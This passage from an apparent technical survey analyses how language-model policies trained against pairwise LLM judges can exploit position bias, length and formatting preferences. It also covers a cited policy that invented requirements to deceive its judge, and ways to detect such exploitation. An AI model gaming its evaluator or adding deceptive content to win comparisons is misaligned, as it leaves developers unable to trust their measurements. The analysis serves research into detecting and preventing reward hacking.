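Every pair whose true preference lies between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes a tie, so preferences of 0.51 and 0.59 have the same average. Every pair outside that band becomes a certain win.

These ties can change the solution of the game. Suppose people prefer X to Y 55% of the time, Y to Z 55% of the time, and X to Z 65% of the time. The true equilibrium is to always answer X. After order averaging with yes/no verdicts, X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z. Always answering Y is now also an equilibrium, because Y never does worse than a tie. While Z remains, self-play favors X over Y, because X scores more against Z. But self-play also pushes Z out, and after that nothing moves the policy from Y to X. The damage is limited, because an answer that ties in this way truly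 beats its rival at least ½ − b of the time. In this example, people prefer Y to X 45% of the time.

A judge that samples its verdict avoids the problem. If it names the first answer with probability J, each verdict is noisy, but the average over both orders equals P in expectation. A judge run at temperature 0, as in the tests by Norman and colleagues, gives nearly the same verdict every time, so the problem affects it fully.

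Statisticians usually put the position effect on a different scale. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds a position term to the Bradley–Terry model, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues add theirs to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' chances. In their notation θ is the strength of the preference for the first of two answers, A, over the second, B, and β is the judge's bias. The log-odds of A are

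A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Dividing the sum of the two lines by 4 gives θ, and dividing their difference by 4 gives β. With only one order, we learn only θ + β, so we can't tell a better answer from a better position.

On this scale, the same offset has different effects on different pairs. The table uses an offset of 1 in the log-odds, so β = 0.5.

| True preference | Shown first | Shown second | Average of the probabilities |
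|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The gap between the two orders is 46 points for an even pair and 19 points for a lopsided one, which would help explain why close pairs flip most. Averaging the probabilities no longer recovers the true preference exactly, because it pulls strong preferences slightly towards one half. Averaging the log-odds would recover it. With either method, the averaged oracle satisfies the symmetry condition, whatever form the bias takes.

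Order averaging also doubles the number of judge calls, from 28 to 56 for a group of eight answers. Some training code may avoid the second call by judging each pair once. If that code always puts the lower-numbered answer first, answer 1 is first in all seven of its comparisons and answer 8 is second in all of its own. With b = 0.1, answer 1's win-rate reward is then 0.1 too high and answer 8's is 0.1 too low. These errors don't depend on what the answers contain, so on average they teach the policy nothing false, but among similar answers they can be larger than the real differences in quality. Choosing the order at random for each pair makes the error smaller on average.

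### Can a policy exploit its position?

A policy writes its answer without knowing which slot the answer will occupy. A constant offset therefore can't teach it anything. The offset's contribution to the average update is

b · E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 however the parameters change.

A policy can gain from text that changes how the judge reads the rival, even when the order of the answers is random or balanced. If a phrase raises an answer's chance of winning by g₁ when the answer comes first and by g₂ when it comes second, its average gain is (g₁ + g₂)/2. A sentence claiming that "Response A" is better might gain 0.2 in the first slot and lose 0.2 in the second, so its average gain is zero and training won't reinforce it. A phrase that sets up a standard the rival then fails to meet might gain 0.2 in the first slot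 and nothing in the second, so averaging over both orders only halves its gain, to 0.1.

Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy invents requirements in its answers. These could sway the judge whether the answer is shown first or second, because the judge sees both answers before it decides. If so, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders would not reduce the gain.

With yes/no verdicts, position bias blocks weak tricks. At b = 0.1, a trick that moves an even comparison to 0.55 wins in one slot and loses in the other, as a plain answer would, but a trick that moves it to 0.65 wins in both. Position bias also blocks small real improvements, so a developer has no reason to want it.

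### Cancelling the bias with a ring

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a way to balance the slots with fewer judge calls. They trained an unreleased research version of their model, which covers English and eight Indian languages, against an LLM judge. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. They arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16 judge calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

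Each answer appears twice, once in the first slot against one neighbour and once in the second slot against the other. If the judge adds b to the first slot, the answer's average probability of winning is

½ · [ (P(y ≻ next) + b) + (P(y ≻ previous) − b) ]

and b drops out. Raj and colleagues say that the design cancels position bias, but they report no measurement of it. Their judge may have had little bias to cancel, because they trained it on every pair in both orders.

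Comparing each answer only with its two neighbours in the ring saves judge calls but adds noise. Suppose the judge ranks all 16 answers consistently and names only the winner of each pair. If the answers are placed at random, the one ranked eighth beats both neighbours 27% of the time and loses to both 20% of the time. Only the best and worst answers get the same results wherever they are placed. A developer with more compute could also compare each answer with the one two places along, which takes 32 calls in total and still puts each answer in each slot equally often.

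The cancellation is also less exact than in order averaging, because the two comparisons involve different rivals. An answer might be shown first against a close rival, where the bias decides the verdict, and second against a much worse one, where it doesn't. It then wins twice when it should have won only once. Such errors even out over many random arrangements, but not in a single ring.

Raj and colleagues add that forcing the judge to pick a winner prevents groups in which every answer gets the same reward. This holds only if quality decides some of the verdicts. If all 16 answers are so close in quality that the judge always picks the one in the first slot, each answer wins once and loses once, and every ranking reward is one half.

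Even with balanced slots, the judge's other preferences affected the policy. Training against the judge raised the policy's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by 13.2 points. But its scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short span copied from a text, because it had learned to wrap the answer in a sentence.

### Is comparing more biased than scoring?

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using the same models to judge pairs of answers. In one, the model saw both answers and picked the better. In the other, it scored each answer separately, and the higher score won. The test used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched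 the human ones.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, scored singly | Adversarial pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Comparing two answers at once worked better than scoring them separately on ordinary pairs, but worse on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on adversarial pairs when it compared the answers, so it favored the superficial answer. Part of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from ties, since a judge that scores answers separately declares a tie when both get the same whole-number score, even if people preferred one.

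The adversarial columns matter more for training, because a policy that exploits its judge writes adversarial answers. But the disadvantage of comparing two answers at once shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest. All the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so for a strong current judge the choice of format may matter little on this test.

Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to explain their verdicts and read 100 explanations that had led to wrong ones. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. They concluded that the judges could identify the faults but that comparing the answers caused the errors. Their remedy has the judge analyse each answer alone before comparing the two. On adversarial pairs, this raised accuracy to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o.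 The analyses can be reused, so a group of eight answers needs eight analyses in addition to its 28 comparisons.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how style alone affects a judge's preference. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which one the judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. On a second judging, the preference reversed in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in about 9% when it scored them separately.

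The judge's probabilities had already been averaged over both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference. Larger judges did no better than small ones. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reversed 38% of its comparisons, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion reversed 33%. This differs from the trend in Jeong and colleagues' results, perhaps because an adversarial pair contains a mistake that a stronger judge can find, while a rewritten answer contains no new mistake.

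A reversal isn't always an error, because MT-Bench has no objectively right verdicts and some people do prefer a confident tone. Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test with objectively right verdicts. They wrote 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only whether the answers followed those instructions. When both answers followed every instruction, the right verdict was a tie. Judges that compared the answers called a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. Judges that scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

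Comparison also failed when one answer was worse. The judge often preferred an assertive answer that broke one or two of the three instructions to a plain answer that followed all of them. When it scored answers one at a time, it stayed about as accurate as before.

Scoring answers one at a time has the opposite weakness. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score rewards neither a confident tone nor a small real improvement.

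Self-play makes the judges' tendency to avoid ties especially harmful. Suppose the policy writes eight answers of equal quality, and three of them sound assertive. If the judge scored each answer separately, the scores would mostly be identical, and GRPO would then make no update. When the judge compares the answers in pairs, they differ only in tone, so tone determines the whole reward. If the judge prefers an assertive answer to a plain one 65% of the time and splits other pairs evenly, the assertive answers have a win rate of 0.61 and the plain ones 0.44.

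After normalisation, each assertive answer gets a reward of about +1.21. The result would be the same if the judge favoured assertiveness only 51% of the time, because GRPO divides by the group's spread, which cancels out the size of the gap.

### Do win-rate rewards reduce hacking?

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing images rather than giving each a scalar score, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores and this distorts scalar rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues trained image generators with GRPO and scalar reward models, and saw scores rise while the pictures got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to an unnaturally dark style. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which images made from the same prompt get nearly identical scores, and dividing by the tiny spread turns negligible differences into full-sized updates.

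Their method uses win rates as rewards instead. They report better stability, much less reward hacking and a gain of 5.84 percentage points on their own benchmark, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

The explanation is less convincing than the result, because GRPO also divides win rates by their spread. In the eight answers above, this turns a negligible preference into a full-sized update in the same way. A judge that must pick a winner amplifies small differences before the division, since it converts a 51% preference into a certain win.

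In another run, Raj and colleagues addressed the same problem without comparisons. They never divided by less than 0.05, so a group of nearly equal rewards produced a small update. Wang, Li and colleagues object that smaller updates still point in the wrong direction if the score is biased. That is true, but biased comparisons also produce updates in the wrong direction.

Win rates do have the advantage of limiting an outlier's influence. If one answer in a group of eight gets an enormous scalar score and the other seven get equal scores, its normalised reward is 2.47. With win rates and consistent verdicts, the best answer gets 1.43. A scalar model that badly overrates one answer therefore moves the policy further in one step than a pairwise model with the same fault.

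Part of the gain in the image experiments may also come from the oracle, because the pairwise reward model was a different model from the scalar ones. An experiment that changed only the format would have one judge both score and compare the same answers, then train a policy on each kind of verdict. Liu and colleagues came close to this with language models. In their experiments, judges that answered without reasoning led to reward hacking in both formats.

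## Why do answers grow longer and more heavily formatted?

In self-play, the judge compares each answer with others from the same policy. If it slightly prefers longer answers, they win more often and training makes them more likely. Answers in the next round are therefore longer, and one must be longer still to have the same advantage. Lists and other formatting can spread in a similar way. Training with scalar reward models also lengthens answers, so self-play is not the only cause. Some of the growth may be an improvement, because people often prefer a fuller answer.

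### How a mild preference compounds

The numbers in this derivation are invented. Suppose that making an answer 10% longer always adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the judge picks it. A 10% longer answer then beats the original with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%, and an answer twice as long wins about 67% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes the policy's answers 10% longer.

| Rounds | Length relative to the start | Win rate of a 10% longer answer over the current policy | Win rate of the current policy over the starting policy | Points gained over the starting policy by the next 10% |
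|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 52.5% | 50.0% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 52.5% | 88.1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 52.5% | 95.3% | 0.4 |

Against a fixed opponent, the incentive to add length shrinks as the policy's win rate approaches 100%. In self-play, the incentive stays the same in every round, while the policy's win rate against itself remains 50%. A scalar optimiser also has a constant incentive, because each 10% increase in length adds 0.1 to the score however long the answer already is.

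How far a round moves the policy depends on how much its answers vary in length. Suppose that the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηw), where w is its win rate. The assumed preference adds c = 1.05 to the log-odds for each unit of log length, so near the average length w rises by about c/4 per unit. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged, which gives

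change in mean log length per round ≈ η · c · s² / 4

With s = 0.3 and η = 4, the change is 0.095, which makes answers 10% longer. The change does not depend on the current length, so answers keep growing at the same rate as long as they keep varying and the judge keeps its preference.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy stops the growth. Under the same assumptions, the equilibrium's mean log length exceeds the reference policy's by c · s² / 4τ. Answers end up 1.6 times as long as the reference policy's at τ = 0.05 and 19 times as long at τ = 0.008. The second figure assumes that the normal distribution holds far into its tail, which it probably doesn't for real answers, but it suggests that answers can still grow a lot under a weak penalty. Methods that make the latest policy the new reference in each round, such as SPPO, don't have this limit.

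Formatting differs from length because an answer can only be turned into a list once. Suppose that a list beats plain text with probability p, and that two answers in the same format tie. If a share q of the policy's answers are lists, the win rates are

list: q/2 + (1 − q)p

plain text: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)/2

If the oracle prefers a list to a plain answer with probability p, lists win against the model's own answers more often than plain answers do, by p − 1/2, whatever share of its answers are already lists. Each training round with step size η therefore adds η(p − 1/2) to the log-odds of writing a list. With p = 0.55 and η = 4, lists go from 10% of answers to half in 11 rounds and to 90% in 22. The growth then slows because few plain answers remain.

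### Measured growth

Gupta and colleagues ran the closest test of the derivation on helpfulness. REINFORCE, which uses a scalar reward model, and Nash-EMA, which uses a pairwise preference model and self-play, converged to answers about 40% to 50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers were lists, as were more than half of Nash-EMA's. On summarisation, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced summaries much longer than those in the dataset, while P3O and PRPO converged to near the average length of the summaries that people had preferred.

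Self-play is not enough to produce the extra length, because P3O and PRPO also play against an average of their past versions and do not produce it. Unlike Nash-EMA, they adjust the oracle against the policy during training, which can weaken a preference for length that the human data do not firmly support. Self-play is not necessary either, since REINFORCE does not use it and its answers grew about as much as Nash-EMA's.

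Nash-EMA might have produced a smaller share of lists because a win rate gives a weaker incentive to satisfy a mild preference. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two methods also used different oracles.

Gupta and colleagues limited generation to 128 tokens on both tasks, which may have narrowed the gap in length. If the limit also applied when they measured length, the pessimistic methods' helpfulness answers averaged at most about 90 tokens, and the other methods' answers had little room to get longer.

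Wu and colleagues report answer lengths for each round on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The models in the first three rows of the table all start from the same Mistral-7B model and use the preference model PairRM as the oracle. The fourth row is a 70-billion-parameter model that another group trained using the model itself as the LLM judge. Lengths are in characters.

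| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| Self-Rewarding model | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh answers from the current policy. IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a related method that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. When repeated in the same way, it can also solve for the Nash equilibrium.

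SPPO's answers grew by 10.7%, 8.8% and 7.1% in successive rounds. The first figure happens to be close to the 10% in the derivation, but the derivation doesn't predict the slowdown that followed. PairRM's preference for length may weaken as answers get longer, or the policy's answers may become less varied. The self-judging model's growth, by contrast, sped up from 42% to 64%. Its judge changed along with the policy, so the judge's preference for length may have changed too.

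Wu and colleagues say that SPPO controls length better than DPO and IPO. Their evidence on DPO is a model released by another company, Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,736 characters, but the answers from their own DPO run ended up only 1% longer than SPPO's. IPO's answers grew much more, by 65% over the three rounds. Since SPPO and IPO both aim for the equilibrium of the same game, the choice of update rule seems to affect length considerably.

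One of their other results doesn't fit the derivation. They had the starting model write 16 answers to each prompt and used PairRM to choose the best. The chosen answers averaged 1,529 characters, 9% fewer than the model's ordinary answers, so PairRM didn't favour length overall in the answers written before training. But three rounds of SPPO with PairRM as the oracle made answers 29% longer. The training prompts came from a different dataset and may have favoured longer answers, or the update may lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to the oracle's preference. When PairRM chose among 16 answers from the SPPO policies, its choices were longer than average by 2.5% after the first round, 0.8% after the second and 0.5% after the third.

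Answers can grow even faster with a scalar oracle. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO on preferences from a reward model produced answers averaging 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that ordinary DPO, with a single round on recorded data, still lengthened answers by 10% to 40%.

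Language models outside these experiments write longer answers too. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the average output length of models without built-in reasoning grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year on benchmark questions. Much else about the models changed over the same period, so the trend can't show how much of the growth comes from preference training.

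### When is a longer answer a better one?

People sometimes want longer answers, so growth isn't exploitation in itself. It becomes exploitation when the oracle rewards length that people don't value.

A hand-picked example from Gupta and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a longer summary is better. The original post is by someone who had a baby a year ago and now gets sore knees and a sore pelvis when running. Nash-EMA's 61-word summary mentions the baby, and PRPO's 18-word summary doesn't. The baby may be the most useful detail for anyone giving advice, but the judge used for evaluation was instructed to prefer very short summaries.

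LLM judges can often recognise when extra length makes an answer more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one answer had been cut short, so the longer one was more complete. All five preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Most also generally preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler, which suggests that a developer could reduce the pressure towards padding by choosing a different judge.

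The same growth can improve answers at first and exploit the oracle later. Suppose people like answers best at 1.5 times the original length, and their preference falls off symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. An answer 2.25 times the original length is then as good as the original. If the oracle learned only that longer is better, and each round adds 10% to the length, the first four rounds improve the answers. By the ninth round, answers are 2.4 times the original length and people would prefer the ones from before training, but the oracle would still give each 10% extension a 52.5% chance of winning.

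Telling the two apart requires comparing the judge's preference for length with people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, defines length bias as how often a judge prefers the longer answer, averaged over both orders of the answers, minus how often people do.

Evidence on human preferences also comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that this correction brings the benchmark's ranking of models closer to the ranking from human votes. This suggests that people value length less than AlpacaEval's judge does, since removing the effect of length should otherwise have moved the rankings apart. However, the rankings compare whole models,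 so they are weaker evidence about small differences between answers from one policy.

The same paper also describes research that was more favourable to longer answers, concluding that they win mainly because they contain more information. The researchers measured information with conditional entropy, which rises when an answer adds content that is hard to predict from what came before. An irrelevant or invented detail can be hard to predict too, so the measure doesn't show that the extra content is useful.

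In Wu and colleagues' tests, SPPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 28.5% over three rounds, an improvement that length alone doesn't explain. IPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third, while its answers grew by 63% and its ordinary win rate rose slightly. This pattern is consistent with IPO exploiting a preference for length. The DPO policy with 5,600-character answers had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, far below its ordinary one.

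*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains after correcting for length. It uses Direct Nash Optimization, a related game-theoretic method that in practice has an LLM grade the policy's answers and then applies DPO to pairs with clearly different grades. Over three rounds of training, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o both graded the training answers and judged the results. Correcting for length doesn't remove GPT-4o's other preferences, which the policies may have learned.

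Arena-Hard's style correction adjusts for length and formatting, so it doesn't correct for the deceptive content in answers from Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy.

On some tasks, extra length is unwanted. Raj and colleagues' judge-trained model wrapped short quotations in sentences that added a median of 9 to 17 tokens. The model still found the right words about as often as before, but unnecessary words count as errors in F1. If the right answer has 3 words and the model adds 12 others, only a fifth of its words are correct and F1 falls from 1 to 0.33.

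### Length penalties that failed and one that held

One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each extra word, but the right amount is hard to set. In the derivation, 10% more length raises the reward by 0.1 in log-odds. If the penalty for that increase is 0.08, the net reward is 0.02, and answers still grow, though more slowly. If it is 0.12, answers shrink each round until the loss in quality from further shortening outweighs the reward for it. Only a penalty of exactly 0.1 keeps length constant, and the right value could differ between prompts and change during training.

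While training their model against the pairwise judge, Raj and colleagues tried three designs for controlling the length of its hidden reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. The judge saw only the answer, so its verdicts did not directly determine how long the reasoning should be.

Researchers first gave the policy a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Its average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved, so the problem did not show in the judge's verdicts.

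The second design set a target length and reduced the reward for going under or over it. Reasoning still became 60% shorter, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME, a secondary-school mathematics competition. Raj and colleagues call a two-sided target an attractor because it draws the policy towards the chosen length even when a problem needs more reasoning.

Raj and colleagues kept the third design, which penalises only reasoning beyond a generous budget. The policy then gains nothing by shortening reasoning already within the budget. They say that this preserved the judge's assessment of quality. They don't give an AIME result for this design, but the judge-trained model whose results they report gained 2.7 points on a combined mathematics measure.

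A budget would work less well for the answers themselves, because the judge sees them. Any preference it has for length would still apply below the budget, so answers would tend to grow until they reached it. A limit suitable for an essay would also let a reply to "thank you" become far too long.

For visible answers, the better evidence is for penalties built into DPO. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* added a length penalty to each round, which prevented most of the growth in length, and its 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* made the training objective less sensitive to length. Answers were 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than with ordinary DPO, and the method had the highest length-controlled win rate of those compared in all six settings. Neither experiment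 used a pairwise judge in self-play, where the penalty would have to offset an incentive to write longer answers in every round.

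## How can exploitation be detected when win rates are the only score?

In self-play, the training reward averages one half at every step, whether the answers are getting better or worse. To detect exploitation, a developer therefore needs a fixed opponent to measure progress against and verdicts from a source that doesn't share the oracle's errors. Such a source is harder to find than a fixed opponent.

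### Why the training reward stays flat

A group's average win-rate reward can't reveal exploitation, because it is the same whatever the answers are. In the reward that Liu and colleagues use, a group of G answers contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one winner. Each win adds 1/(G − 1) to an answer's reward, so the rewards add up to G/2 and average one half, or zero after GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

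Training code could query the judge twice per pair instead of once, showing the answers in each order and crediting only the answer shown first in each call. The average reward would equal the share of calls in which the first answer wins. It could drift during training, but it would reflect the judge's position bias rather than the quality of the answers.

The spread of the rewards is hardly more informative. In a group of eight with yes/no verdicts, the standard deviation is about 0.35 if the judge ranks the answers consistently and about 0.20 if its verdicts are random. A falling spread means the judge is distinguishing the answers less reliably, which could happen because they are all good or because they all contain the same trick.

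*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) addresses the same problem in a different setting, training GPT-3.5 by having it negotiate with copies of itself. In the strictly competitive version, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average score is always zero and cannot show whether the model is improving. The researchers therefore had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4. The models had become better at reaching valid agreements with their copies, but they did no better against GPT-4.

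### What a fixed opponent adds

A policy's win rate over a fixed model, such as GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues used, can rise and fall, but it saturates near 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an extra 0.5 in log-odds lifts the win rate from 50% to 62%, from 95% to 97%, and from 99% to 99.4%.

Noise also makes large leads harder to measure. With n test prompts and a win rate p, the standard error of the estimated lead in log-odds is 1/√(n p (1 − p)). For 250 prompts, that is 0.13 at a win rate of 50% and 0.64 at 99%, so measuring the lead equally precisely at 99% would take about 25 times as many prompts.

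A developer can switch to a stronger opponent when this happens. But adding up leads over successive opponents assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that game-theoretic training was meant to avoid.

A fixed opponent also doesn't help detect exploitation if the training oracle judges the matches. The policy that exploited Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning pairwise judge kept beating GPT-4o according to that judge.

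### What a small duality gap measures

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu and colleagues say duality gaps "measure alignment quality". They calculate the gap from the oracle's preferences, so it measures alignment quality only if the oracle is right. Without a KL penalty, the gap equals 2w − 1, where w is the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy.

The earlier example with two faulty oracles shows how misleading the gap can be. People prefer A to both B and C, but Oracle 1 ranks B above A, and Oracle 2 ranks C above A.

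| Policy | Gap under Oracle 1 | Gap under Oracle 2 | Gap under true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

If training with Oracle 1 moves the policy from A to B, the measured gap falls from 0.20 to 0, which would look to the developer like perfect convergence, while the true gap grows from 0 to 0.20.

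If the oracle is off by at most ε on every pair, the measured gap is within 2ε of the true gap. Finding ε requires human verdicts on the policy's own answers, which the developer doesn't have.

The gap is also hard to measure for a language model because it depends on the strongest opponent among all possible policies. In practice, a developer can train a challenger and measure how often it wins, but this gives only a lower bound, so a weak challenger makes the gap look small.

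### Checks that bring in outside information

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | tricks that work only on the training oracle | tricks that also fool the gold judge |
| Hidden answers | convincing wrong answers | faults in tasks without a checkable answer |
| Length-controlled win rate | wins due to longer answers | formatting, tone and false claims |
| Style control | wins due to length, headings, lists and bold text | tone and deceptive content |
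| Second judge from another family | errors peculiar to the training oracle | biases that judges share |
| Human comparison | disagreement between the oracle and people | errors that people don't notice |

The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment caught the policies trained against non-reasoning judges and missed the ones that invented rules.

Scoring answers against a key hidden from the judge is harder to exploit because the score doesn't depend on the judge. Zhou measured the gap between pass rate and accuracy, and also the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When the model judged its own answers, this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06 during training, so by the end its verdicts carried almost no information about correctness.

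Zhou also computes a warning sign without a training run, by multiplying the policy's error rate by the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. For the 4-billion-parameter model this was about 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.51. Zhou found that settings with a higher product later developed worse exploitation.

Both measures are for judges that grade one answer at a time. With a pairwise oracle, a developer could use the answer key to find pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which make up about a third of random pairs when the policy's accuracy is 20%. The developer could then count how often the oracle prefers the wrong answer. If that share rises during training, the policy's errors are becoming more convincing.

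Public benchmarks with fixed answers are a cheaper version of the same check. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with several preference methods and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Every method raised the length-controlled win rate by 4 to 9 points, but the average score over seven benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and common sense changed by −0.7 to +1.5 points.

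One of the baselines was SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. It gained 5 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, dropped from 70.8 to 63.4. The judge's score alone would not have revealed this loss. TruthfulQA can't show what caused the drop, and preference training can damage a model's knowledge even when the model isn't exploiting the oracle.

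Small benchmark gains need the same care. Wu and colleagues stress that only their method scored above zero on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, but its score was 3.33%, or one problem out of 30.

### Correcting for length and style

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that answer length can easily change a judge's preference. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate over its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

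To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model's answers to the 805 prompts:

P(judge prefers the model on prompt x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ γₓ )

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the effect of length. Because tanh levels off at 1, very large differences count little more than large ones. The last term covers the prompt's difficulty, γₓ, and how strongly difficulty affects this model, ψ.

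The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ γₓ) over the prompts. Setting Δ to zero, as if both answers were equally long, removes the length term.

Suppose that θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and prompt difficulty has no effect. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model wins σ(0.26), or 57%, of its comparisons. Without the length term, it wins σ(−0.5), or 38%.

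With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this result consistent with those models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

A developer could exploit the length correction by shortening answers on prompts where the model does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and the correction would remove them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on the length coefficient φ, so the regression attributes results to the model's strength before length.

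That penalty probably makes self-play's length growth harder to detect. If a policy lengthens all its answers by a similar amount, the length difference hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from θ. The penalty then assigns most of the advantage from length to the model's strength, and the correction doesn't remove it.

Style control extends the idea to formatting. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, uses a Bradley–Terry regression that also includes differences in answer length and in the density of headings, bold text and lists. Length had the most influence of these features.

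In Liu and colleagues' Arena-Hard results for creative writing, the correction cut the win rate of OpenThinker2-32B from 35.3% to 4.2%, and that of the policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge from 99.2% to 90.8%. The second drop is smaller in percentage points, but both are about 2.5 in log-odds, so style helped the deceptive policy about as much as it helped OpenThinker. The policy's remaining advantage, which includes the effect of its invented requirements, was still enough to win about 90% of comparisons.

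Style control can also move a score in the wrong direction. The policy trained against a single-answer reasoning judge scored 85.6% on creative writing without style control and 89.6% with it.

People also like longer answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), which collects human votes between models, estimates a positive effect of answer length in both stages of its voting, at 0.17 (with an interval that includes zero) and 0.39. In 2024, Arena.ai published an estimate of 0.25 for its own votes. Setting style differences to zero therefore removes some of what people want as well as the judge's excess preference for style. To measure that excess, a developer has to fit the same regression to human votes and compare the coefficients with the judge's.

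### When the evaluator shares the oracle's bias

Suppose training doubles the length of the answers, people don't care about length, and the training oracle picks the longer answer 67% of the time. If the evaluator picks the longer answer 65% of the time, the win rates measured by both will rise, just as they would if the answers had improved.

In the helpfulness experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the evaluator favored long answers and lists, as the preference model did. This became clear when they changed the evaluator's instructions.

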